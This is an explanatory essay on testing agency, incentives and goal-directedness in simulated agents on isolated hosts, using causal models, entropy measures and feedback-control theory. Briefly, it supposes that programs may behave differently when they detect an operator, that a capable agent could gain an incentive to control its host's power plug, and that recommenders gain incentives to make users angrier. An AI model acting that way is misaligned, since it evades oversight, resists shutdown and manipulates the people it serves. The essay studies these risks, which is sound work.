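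The patients who responded only on a scanner show that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which ways of reconnecting it we consider. If we model only their limbs and eyelids, nothing they do has any effect. If we add a scanner that can detect their answers, they may have a decision to make, but it would be strange to say that the scanner turned them into agents. It seems better to say that a disconnected system is still an agent if it would adapt once we reconnected it.

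### What the guarantee requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find exactly the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utilities, and these links tie together everything that belongs to the agent without tying it to another agent.
- Agents respond optimally to every change that the experimenter makes to a mechanism.
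- When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes according to any fixed rule.

With less than this, the algorithms can still find a decision, but they may also report decisions that don't exist. They can find a decision only if the model includes the utility or a variable between the decision and the utility, and if the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can learn about.

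The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot work towards the same utility, the second algorithm treats them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent, such as a simulated trader whose bids affect its own profits only because rivals know its strategy and plan around it. The trader's choice has no direct path to its profits, so the algorithm classifies the choice as a chance variable.

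Sometimes it is correct to treat several parts as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that the actor and critic of a learning program form a single agent in a coarser model, at least in a simple one-step case where the combined agent's utility is the reward. So a sealed simulation of a thousand traders might contain a thousand agents or one, depending on how finely we describe it.

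Optimal responses and consistent tie-breaking are demanding requirements for a real learner. Suppose a mouse tries right first, then alternates sides until it gets some cheese, and then stays with that side. On ordinary ice, it settles on the right with probability 0.89 when the cheese is usually on the right and 0.38 when it is usually on the left, so it adapts, though imperfectly. If we make the mouse land on the right whatever it chooses, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.53. It still responds to the cheese odds when its choice makes no difference, because where it settles depends on early luck. It therefore fails the second condition, and the algorithms don't count it as an agent.

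That verdict seems too harsh. A real learner's response may never disappear completely, so a practical version of the test would have to measure how much the response changes when we remove the choice's effects.

### The three runs

In the inner frame, the sealed run contains the same agent as the connected run. The same code relates the same variables, so the mouse would respond to a change in the ice or the cheese odds in the same way in both runs. Unplugging the host leaves the mouse's choice connected to its position, which is the connection that matters here.

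In the outer frame, the sealed host's output is always blank. Because the output has only one possible value, it can't respond to anything, so there is no decision. Tests based on inputs and outputs rated this host optimal for every goal at once, which was hard to interpret, so "no decision" is a more useful answer.

Suppose that in the connected run, the operator waits for each move to appear on the screen and then decides whether to click and put the cheese under the mouse. The mouse learns to go right or left, depending on which moves the operator rewards. If the clicks no longer depend on what is on the screen, the mouse has no reason to prefer either side, however often the clicks come. So in the outer frame, the move on the screen is a decision and the operator's click is its utility. This is true even if the operator never touches the mouse, because the test also covers what would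 happen if they did.

Sealing the host removes this second agent, or at least this second description of the same code. In the read-out run, the host prints a number but gets no feedback during the run that could change how it produces the number. The outer frame therefore contains no decision in that run either, unless we include the people who read the result and might rewrite the program.

### When nobody can intervene

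Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables, including mechanisms, that they know how to measure and set. Nobody can do either on a sealed host while the program is running. A reader of Kenton and colleagues' online summary objects more generally that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if we can't intervene on it and can observe it only through the variable it controls.

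The objection is serious for a mechanism in an economy, for example, but weaker for a program, where q is a number in the code. As with the maze, we can change that number and rerun the program on another host. Kenton and colleagues expect software simulations to suit their method especially well because such experiments are easy to run.

We can learn about the sealed run from the rerun even though they are different runs. Engineers crash one car to learn about others of the same model, and two copies of a program are far more alike than two cars. The sealed run could also have a disposition to adapt that it never shows, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped.

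We might also want to know what would have happened in that same run if the cheese had been on the other side, which is usually much harder to work out. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even exact knowledge of how each action changes the odds doesn't generally determine what would have followed a different action on a particular occasion. We would also have to know the noise and how it would have combined with the other action. This is unusually easy for the sealed mouse because the seed fixes the noise. If we still have the seed and the code, and the program uses its random numbers in the same order, a rerun with the cheese moved gives the exact answer.

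Some programs might behave differently when they detect a network or an operator. The best way to test them is to change the cheese odds before starting another sealed or read-out run. This doesn't break the isolation, because an isolated run can start from any values we choose. We can therefore apply the test to isolated systems without opening them, though somebody has to see the results of at least some runs.

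If the machine has destroyed the only copy of the program, we can no longer run the experiment. Like erasing the record, this only deprives us of evidence.

### Frozen policies and replays

Many AI systems learn a policy by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and adjusting towards those that bring more reward. Developers usually freeze the policy once training ends. If its actions then began to have different effects, the policy would stay the same, although retraining would produce a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy. Likewise, they generally count the thermostat's designers as agents but not the thermostat.

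The fixed mouse may have such a history. A programmer could run the learning mouse until it settled on the right, then copy that answer into a single line of code. If the programmer then seals the host, the sealed run contains no agent by this test, although a longer history that includes the learning does. Whether a run contains an agent is therefore a separate question from whether an agent produced its contents.

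A frozen chess program responds to the position on the board, but if we changed how the knight moves, it would go on planning for the old knight. In a reasonable sense it doesn't adapt, so it fails this test of agency even though it beats everyone who plays it. But the test result is a poor guide to how effectively a system will pursue something under the conditions it was trained for. Kenton and colleagues say that someone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system in their analysis.

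The test can count too much as an agent when we apply it to a system together with its history. A sealed replay of a learning mouse's recorded moves fails the test because it doesn't respond when we move the cheese. But the replay would have been different if we had moved the cheese before making the recording, so the replay and the original run together pass, even though all the adapting took place in the original run. By the same reasoning, a footprint would be part of an agent, since it would be somewhere else if the walker had had a reason to go another way. Saying where the adaptation happens is more informative than counting the whole history as one agent.

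### Adapting within a single run

A fixed program can still adapt if it has a memory, such as the learning mouse's tallies. Freezing a policy rules out adaptation only if nothing else carries information from one round to the next.

Language models can adapt to changed consequences without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, but its next step still depends on all the text it has been given so far. If that text includes a notice that a command now deletes a file instead of saving it, the model can adapt by no longer using the command.

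MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues place language models in the last group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it then does compared with the best it could have done, and how many kinds of change it can handle.

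The length of a run can therefore matter more than whether it is sealed. In a sealed run of a thousand rounds, a language model with a record of its earlier moves could learn that the cheese had moved, but in a sealed run of one round it could learn this only from the starting text.

Fast learners make the distinction between ordinary variables and mechanisms less clear. The reader who objected to hidden mechanisms also points out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others may plan for this. A mouse that reads a notice saying "cheese on the left today" raises a similar problem. If we include the notice as a variable, the mouse has a fixed policy of going to the side written on the notice. If we leave the notice out and treat it as the way the mouse learns about the cheese, the policy changes with the cheese odds. Either way, the verdict doesn't depend on whether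 the host is online.

### What adaptive agents must know

The learning mouse adapts by trial and error, which takes many rounds. Some agents can adjust as soon as they hear what has changed. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned to do this reliably. They imagine a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

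They prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of known changes, its policies contain an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The proof includes a method for extracting the model. Suppose a spectator bets on which side the cheese is. We announce that we will move it to the left with probability m and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − m), so a spectator who bets optimally switches from right to left when m reaches 4/9. Someone who saw only the bets could use that switching point to calculate the original probability of 0.9. With enough tests of this kind, we can reconstruct the causes of the cheese's position, and the causes of those causes.

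The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent. For a slightly worse one, the error grows in proportion to how far the agent is from perfect. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice doesn't influence its environment. That includes the spectator but not the mouse, because the mouse's choices move it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the mouse's.

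Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their surroundings, but these agents have to handle new goals instead of new environments. Each goal is a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, then the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

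√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In a larger icy world, suppose a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.75. If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of 101 goals, the error is at most about 0.065.

To get the estimate, we ask the agent to commit, before attempting the step many times, to succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. As we raise r, a good agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at around the number of successes it should expect. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on an agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the world's probabilities quite accurately on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

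None of this applies to an agent whose goal is only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, does not constrain the probabilities. Our mouse is in much the same position. When it goes right, we learn only that right is better, which is true whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it. The mouse can work out which side is better from its two tallies, which contain no information about ice. So a system can pass the adaptation test without a model of its world.

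### How much is in the model

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that the information is in its policy. They do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. The result holds even in a world where every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals are about the real states, and an agent with unlimited time can move around until it achieves one, perhaps without noticing. All the information about the world is in the agent's first move, which commits it to whichever of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had limited time. If the goals concerned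 only what the agent could observe, it wouldn't need to know the underlying states.

Nayebi requires good performance only on average across a set of tasks, and shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment must also have a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different prospects. The argument starts with simple choices like the mouse's. If going right succeeds with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3, a mouse that goes left with probability w falls short of the best possible result by a fraction w × 0.4/0.7, so a mouse that performs well must rarely go left. If both directions succeed with probability 0.5, the shortfall is zero whatever the mouse does, and its performance gives no evidence about what it knows.

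For worlds that the agent can see completely, Nayebi assumes that actions make a difference and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Both assumptions may fail for a simulated agent that the program has walled in. Sealing the host doesn't make either one fail, because the environment in these theorems is the world the agent acts in, which here is the simulated one.

A capable general agent on a sealed host would therefore have to contain a model of its simulated world. The theorems give no reason to expect a model of the host or the room, since none of the agent's goals depend on them. But if the programmers designed the simulated world to resemble ours, much of what the agent had learned about its world would also be true of ours.

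## Measuring what a simulated agent has an incentive to influence

An agent that knows a lot about our world may have no reason to change it. A simulated trader could learn how wheat markets work from realistic prices and still gain nothing if the real price of wheat changed. So besides asking whether something is an agent, we can ask which variables it is an agent with respect to. We ask whether the agent could get more of what it wants by influencing a given variable, such as the price of wheat or the temperature of the machine room.

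### Ability and interest

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduces the *instrumental control incentive* for this purpose. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if it can affect its own utility through that variable. The definition applies to a causal model in which someone has already marked one variable as the agent's decision and at least one as its utility.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test in *Incentives from a causal perspective* with a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through the variable being studied, and the second affects the world in every other way. If changing the first copy can change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over that variable.

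The mouse has an incentive to influence its own position. If the first copy of its decision is "right", the chance of cheese is 0.7, and if it is "left", 0.3. Suppose the mouse also leaves pawprints, which no other part of the program reads. A copy of the decision that affected only the pawprints could put them on either side without changing the chance of cheese.

We can often check the diagram's arrows instead of running the thought experiment. The agent can have this incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility (or ends at the variable, if it is the utility itself). *Agent Incentives* proves that this criterion is sound and complete. Without such a path there is never an incentive, and for any diagram with one, some choices of numbers produce an incentive, though others may not. For example, if the cheese is equally likely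 to be on either side, the path through the mouse's position remains, but the mouse gains nothing by changing its position.

The path has to start at the decision. Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green, would also like to control the weather, but he can't, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it. The weather only has *value of control* for him, meaning he would gain from setting it if he could. Likewise, the mouse's chance of getting the cheese would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 if it could always keep its footing, and to 0.75 if it could always put the cheese on the right.

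| Variable | Does the mouse's choice affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse's position | Yes | Yes | Instrumental control incentive |
| The cheese's position | No | Yes | Value of control only |
| The pawprints | Yes | No | Side effect |
| A lamp in the machine room, in the sealed run | No | No | None of these |

An incentive is a property of the situation, so the fixed mouse has the same incentives as the learning mouse, although it would never respond to a change in them. An agent can also do a lot of damage to things it has no incentive to influence. For example, a driver may run over a hedgehog despite gaining nothing by it.

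### The mouse and the room

In the sealed run, nothing in the room lies on a path from the mouse's choice to its score, so the mouse has no instrumental control incentive over anything there. It has none in the read-out run either, because nothing its choices affect in the room goes on to affect the score. Those choices change only the number that somebody reads at the end, and perhaps what that person does next.

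In the connected run, the mouse's incentives depend on what the operator does. If the operator only watches, any effect the mouse has on them is a side effect. If they move the cheese in response to what they see, a causal path runs from the mouse's choice through the screen, the operator and the cheese to the score. The mouse would then normally have an incentive to influence what the operator does.

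The sealed mouse cannot affect the room, but it could still have an interest in what happens there. By definition, nothing can get into the sealed run, but a real host computer stops when someone pulls the plug. The plug therefore affects the score, and the mouse would gain from controlling it. If we connected the host to something that could reach the plug, the mouse could acquire an instrumental control incentive over the plug without any change in its goal. A mouse that only compares two tallies would be unlikely to discover the benefit of controlling the plug, but a more capable agent might.

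The criterion covers one agent making a single decision. We can apply it to the learning mouse by treating the mouse's policy for all thousand rounds as one decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only when there is a single agent. In a simulation with many traders, we could analyze one trader by holding the others' policies fixed, but the others would in fact adjust. The actor and critic show how a single-agent analysis can mislead. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the reward, although no path to its own utility runs through the reward.

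### Predicted clicks

Another problem arises even with one agent and one decision. Some researchers worry that a system that recommends posts or videos will nudge its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and therefore easier to get clicks from. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a model of the user's opinions as they were before the system showed them anything.

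In the resulting diagram, the recommendation affects the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. Since no path to the utility runs through the real user's later opinions, the system has no instrumental control incentive over them, and any change it causes in them is a side effect.

Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the user model came from. Companies commonly train such models on records of users' past clicks. Suppose each recorded session had two posts, and users clicked on angry and calm first posts equally often. But they clicked on the second post 60% of the time after seeing an angry first post and 40% of the time after seeing a calm one, because the angry post had changed their views. A model trained on these records will predict more clicks for sessions that open with an angry post, so the recommender will open with one. If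 angry posts had put users off instead, the model would predict fewer clicks for those sessions, and the recommender would open with a calm post.

The recommender's policy therefore depends on how people react to what it shows them, even though the current user's reaction is never counted in its score. Kenton and colleagues think we can describe such a system as influencing the user in a goal-directed way, because it would behave differently if its recommendations influenced people differently.

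Kenton and colleagues accept that the original proposal was probably meant for another kind of model, and *Agent Incentives* attaches a condition about how the clicks must be predicted. But the same diagram fits both kinds of model, so it doesn't show whether the system is safe. That depends on the mechanism variables, which set how each variable responds to its causes. Here, the mechanism for predicted clicks responds to the mechanism for the user's opinions. They say we can trust the path criterion only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

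Suppose we now run the trained recommender and its user model on a sealed host. Nobody will see the posts it chooses, and its choices can't affect people's opinions or anything else outside the machine. But real people's reactions determined how it ranks posts, and it will still choose the ones that would make those people angrier. A system's goal can therefore depend on the outside world even when its actions can't affect that world. This doesn't break the isolation, because the records of those reactions went in before the run started.

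Dependence of this kind is often harmless. If the programmer set the simulated cheese odds to 0.9 after noticing that the cheese in her own larder is usually on the right, the mouse's policy depends on her larder. But it would be odd to say that the mouse is trying to influence the larder, since the program contains no information about how larders respond to mice. The recommender's records, however, all describe how people respond to posts. Its policy is therefore already suited to changing opinions, and it would start to change them if someone published its choices from a read-out run.

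The simple mouse passes the extra check because the chances p and q are constants in the code and don't adapt to anything during the run. We can therefore trust the diagram, which shows no incentive to influence the room.

### Putting a number on it

Paths of arrows give only a yes or a no, and they concern what an ideal agent could gain. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which we have already used, gives a score for actual behaviour instead. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision between n options, it is

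MEG = max over m of E[log m(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is what the agent observed, d is what it did, and E is the average over the situations that come up and the choices the agent makes in them. Each m is a prediction of the agent's behaviour that assumes it has the goal in question. The first logarithm measures how well m predicts what the agent did, and the second measures how well blind guessing does. If there are several decisions, we add up the differences.

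The candidates for m are the policies that are as random as possible (that is, have the highest entropy) for a given level of success. The randomness keeps m from assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision these policies have the form

m(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where U is the utility, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets how strongly m favours the better options. If β is zero, m is a coin toss, and as β grows, m comes closer to always choosing the best option. A negative β favours the worse ones.

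Consider a mouse that goes to the better side, the right, 90% of the time. Its chance of cheese is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Only one policy succeeds exactly that often, so the best m also goes right with probability 0.9, which takes a β of about 5.5. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits:

- The prediction from the goal averages 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47.
- Blind guessing averages log₂ 0.5 = −1.
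- The mouse's score towards the cheese is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this 0.37, on the scale where their 80% mouse scored 0.19.

Now we score the same mouse for the goal of keeping the lamp in the machine room lit. In the sealed run, the mouse's choice has no effect on the lamp, so every policy does equally well. The most random policy is the coin toss, so it is the only candidate for m. It predicts as well as blind guessing, so the score is −1 − (−1) = 0.

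### Small leaks and distant goals

The score doesn't depend on how much influence the mouse has. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a constant leaves the score unchanged, because a change in β can compensate. If p is 0.51, going right raises the chance of cheese by only 0.016, but a mouse that goes right 90% of the time still scores 0.53 bits. If p is exactly 0.5, the same mouse scores zero.

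The zero for the room is just as fragile. A real host gives off heat, so if the instructions for going right used slightly more electricity than those for going left, the 90% mouse would score 0.53 bits towards warming the room, even if the difference were a billionth of a degree. That score would be poor evidence that the mouse wanted a warmer room.

We can expose a spurious goal like this by varying the situation. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, and goes towards it 90% of the time. It again scores 0.53 bits towards the cheese. A mouse that wanted to warm the room would favour the right wherever the cheese was, but this one goes right only half the time overall. The hypothesis that it wants to warm the room therefore predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, and its score for that goal drops to zero.

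Goals can also be too distant to measure directly. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps when everything that connects a decision to a distant outcome passes through some intermediate variable. If we allow any utility function over either variable, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow.

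For a connected host, this means we don't have to list every possible goal a program might have in the outside world. If the program can affect the world only through the host's output, and nothing else links the two, its score towards the output is an upper limit on its score towards anything in the outside world. In the sealed run, that limit is zero. With an open connection, the limit may be too high to be useful, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, scoring a language model towards the text it produces would tell us little.

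One test of the measure used a small grid where a walker tries to reach a corner while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. The best possible walker scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, but only between 16.8 and 21.4 when the goal covered two, three or four squares. More policies succeed when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the walker was trying to reach it. An agent in a simulated world where most policies succeed might therefore get a low score for a goal that it really has.

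### What a zero means

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when nothing an agent does can affect a goal, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. Strictly speaking, then, the sealed mouse is as goal-directed towards the lamp as it could be. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering then scores the same as a determined search for black holes. In both cases, the measure does not distinguish between having no goal and being unable to pursue one.

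MacDermott and colleagues already accepted much of this, warning that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. We read the paralysed patient's score of zero the same way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about brains, whose capacity for agency doesn't shrink when the body can't carry out their intentions.

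One remedy is to take ability into account. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does at a task with how well it could have done if it had fully used its capabilities. A model scores 1 if the two are equal, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 by doing its best. If the score is linear between these points, our 90% mouse would score (0.66 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.8 for cheese.

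The mouse's best and random results for the lamp are the same, so the calculation divides zero by zero. "Undefined" seems a better answer than "zero", since the sealed run gives no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard think that an approach like this could in theory deal with their black hole, but it can't show what the mouse would do about the lamp if the mouse could reach the switch.

In the sealed run, the recommender scores zero towards real users' opinions, whatever it chooses. If someone publishes its choices and it always opens with the angry post, it gets the maximum score towards making users angrier, although its policy hasn't changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that a model of the world guides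 what it does. Moving an agent from a sealed host to a connected one changes its environment, so a score of zero before the move doesn't guarantee a score of zero afterwards.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard's broader objection, described earlier, is that such a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They add that the model can be bad. The simplest version assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible moves grows.

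The second problem is less serious for a run that has already finished. The other mouse followed some policy, which we can treat as part of the first mouse's surroundings. This lets us score what happened in that run, but it doesn't tell us how the two mice would adapt to each other in a new one.

The best reply to the broader objection is that comparing runs doesn't require the score to be an inner property of the mouse. We can keep the same model, variables and behaviour, and change only whether the host is connected. As we saw, sealing the host leaves the mouse's score towards the cheese unchanged and removes its score towards making the operator's screen flash. Both results hold even if the score only describes how well the model fits the system. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using these measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use the measures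 where appropriate.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system avoids the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They also argue that a goal needn't be entirely internal. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

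Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by looking at activity inside a single system. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and asked it to walk to a goal square. They could decode a rough map of its position and the goal's from its internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps distinguish a model that doesn't pursue the goal from one that is wrong about where the goal is. In principle, the same method would work on a program that can't affect anything outside its host, if somebody can inspect a copy.

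It doesn't settle every question about the model's goals. When Arghal and colleagues left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. We could say that the model had a weak desire for keys or that it wrongly expected to need one. These descriptions imply different things about what it would do if someone told it that the key was useless.

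Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do than try to measure their goals. This would require at least a read-out run, since someone has to see the results. They acknowledge a good objection, that the ways people use AI systems keep changing, so a simulation built around today's uses may be a poor guide to later ones.

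## Testing for feedback control

A thermostat keeps a room warm by detecting when the room is too cold and turning on the heat, and it needs no model of how heat works. In the 1940s, this kind of self-correction became the basis of a theory of purpose that covers both animals and machines. Isolation looks like a serious problem for anything that depends on self-correction, since a thermostat that can't detect the temperature can't regulate it.

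### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the thing behaving reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right. A clock isn't, although it serves its owner's purposes, because its hands aren't heading for any final position. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

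*Negative feedback* distinguishes the torpedo from an ordinary gun. The torpedo uses signals from its target to detect how far off it is and reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time, though not necessarily throughout. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its movement by sight on the way.

A single round of the mouse's life is like the snake's strike, except that the mouse doesn't see its target beforehand. But over many rounds, the learning mouse uses the results of earlier moves as feedback, while the fixed mouse ignores them. An ordinary thermostat also uses feedback, so it counts as purposeful by this test, although it failed the causal one.

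### Cutting the loop

Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and the outside temperature is 0. Every ten minutes, the room loses a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. At 20 degrees it loses 2 degrees, and the heater normally puts back 2. The thermostat also measures the error, which is the target minus the actual temperature, and adds half of it to the heater's output.

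A cold front now lowers the outside temperature to −10. In the first ten minutes the room loses 3 degrees and gains 2, so it falls to 19. The thermostat responds to the error of 1 by adding half a degree of heat. The room then loses 2.9 degrees and gains 2.5, which brings it to 18.6. If we cut the wire from the thermometer, the heater just keeps supplying 2 degrees:

| Time since the cold front | Error with the loop intact | Error with the wire cut |
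|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 minutes | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 minutes | 1.65 | 4.1 |
| 100 minutes | 1.67 | 6.5 |
| In the long run | 1.67 | 10.0 |

Feedback limits the error here but doesn't remove it, because this thermostat supplies extra heat only while the room is too cold. A stronger correction can increase the error. If the thermostat corrected by twice the error and could cool as well as heat, the room would swing between too hot and too cold, and each swing would be 10% larger than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the effects of damage to the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. A patient lifting a glass of water may swing it more and more widely as it nears their mouth.

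Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider correcting errors a primitive way to regulate, since an error has to occur first. It is better to respond to the cause. If we blow ice-cold air past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already detected the cold. Our thermostat could do the same with an outdoor thermometer. It would add one degree of heat as soon as the front arrived, and the room would stay at 20. But its estimate of how quickly the room loses heat would have to be accurate, and without an indoor thermometer it could never detect an error in that estimate.

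### Which world the loop runs through

We can simulate the thermostat, the room and the cold front in a program, where the temperature is a number in memory and the heater is an instruction that adds to it. When the program runs on a sealed host, the errors are the same as in the table. To cut this feedback loop, we would have to delete the instruction that passes the temperature to the thermostat, because unplugging the network cable would leave that instruction in place.

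The definition of feedback doesn't require the loop to pass through our world. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish an object from its surroundings and define input as any outside event that changes the object, and output as any change the object makes in its surroundings. In this sense, the simulated room is the simulated thermostat's surroundings.

Their energy requirement is harder to apply. They classify purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for its output. The mouse supplies none, because its world has no energy and the host runs on mains electricity. Taken literally, this requirement disqualifies the mouse in both the isolated and the connected run. Energy matters more in theories that require an agent to maintain itself physically.

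Other feedback loops may run through the same machine. Suppose the operator of the connected run makes the ice less slippery whenever the mouse's success rate falls below 60%. This loop has a target and a correction, but the operator is the controller, and sealing the host cuts the loop. Most computers also have a fan that speeds up when the processor gets hot. That loop is in our world and keeps working in a sealed run, but it has nothing to do with the mouse. If someone says there is feedback control in the box, we need to ask whether they mean the fan's loop or the mouse's.

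### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby's title implies that regulating something requires a model of it. If that were true, a successful regulator on a sealed host would have to contain a model, and we could ask which world it represented.

They illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Disturbances, such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, affect the rest of the system, S. The regulator, R, is whatever happens in the hunter's brain. Together, R and S determine the outcome, Z. The hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbances.

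For the theorem, they use a different standard. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of what the system does, R = h(S).

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another to the same event in S, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other could make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. So all the responses an optimal regulator gives to the same event must lead to the same outcome. We can keep one response for each event and drop the rest, which leaves a function from S to R.

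This is a much weaker result than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, though they call those unnecessarily complex. The function h can also be constant, so if the same response is always best, a device that gives it every time counts as a "model" of the system. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, not that it works out the state itself. The essay offers a modified theorem with a condition under which the regulator must build an internal model.

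Low entropy also indicates consistency rather than success. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that always goes left gets it 30% of the time. Both have an outcome entropy of 0.88 bits, so by this standard they are equally good regulators.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the *internal model principle*. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate it for an environment, a "plant" (the thing to be controlled) and a controller. In our example, these are the weather, the room and the thermostat. The principle rests on four assumptions:

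1. The environment runs by itself. The plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its current state and no longer on its input.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

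A *model* here is a simplified copy of the original system. Each state of the original corresponds to one state of the model, every state of the model corresponds to at least one state of the original, and corresponding states always lead to corresponding states. The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system of environment, plant and controller. Adding the fourth implies that it also models the environment alone.

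Suppose it is always 0 degrees outside by day and −10 by night. A heater with a clock could supply 2 degrees every ten minutes by day and 3 by night. Once the clock is set correctly, it serves as a simplified model of the weather, and the room stays at exactly 20 without any corrections based on the thermometer.

At that point, we could cut the thermometer's wire and the room would stay warm. So a regulator that satisfies these assumptions no longer needs input once it has reached its target, but it still needs output, because the heater has to heat the room. It needed input earlier to reach the target from any starting point, and would need it again if an unexpected cold front arrived.

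Baltieri and colleagues regard the third assumption as strong. A thermostat exposed to random draughts must keep reacting to them, so it never reaches a point where it ignores its input. They find the fourth assumption hard to justify at all. They also stress that the model is a relation between two descriptions, which an engineer can state from outside, and that it need not correspond to a separate part inside the controller.

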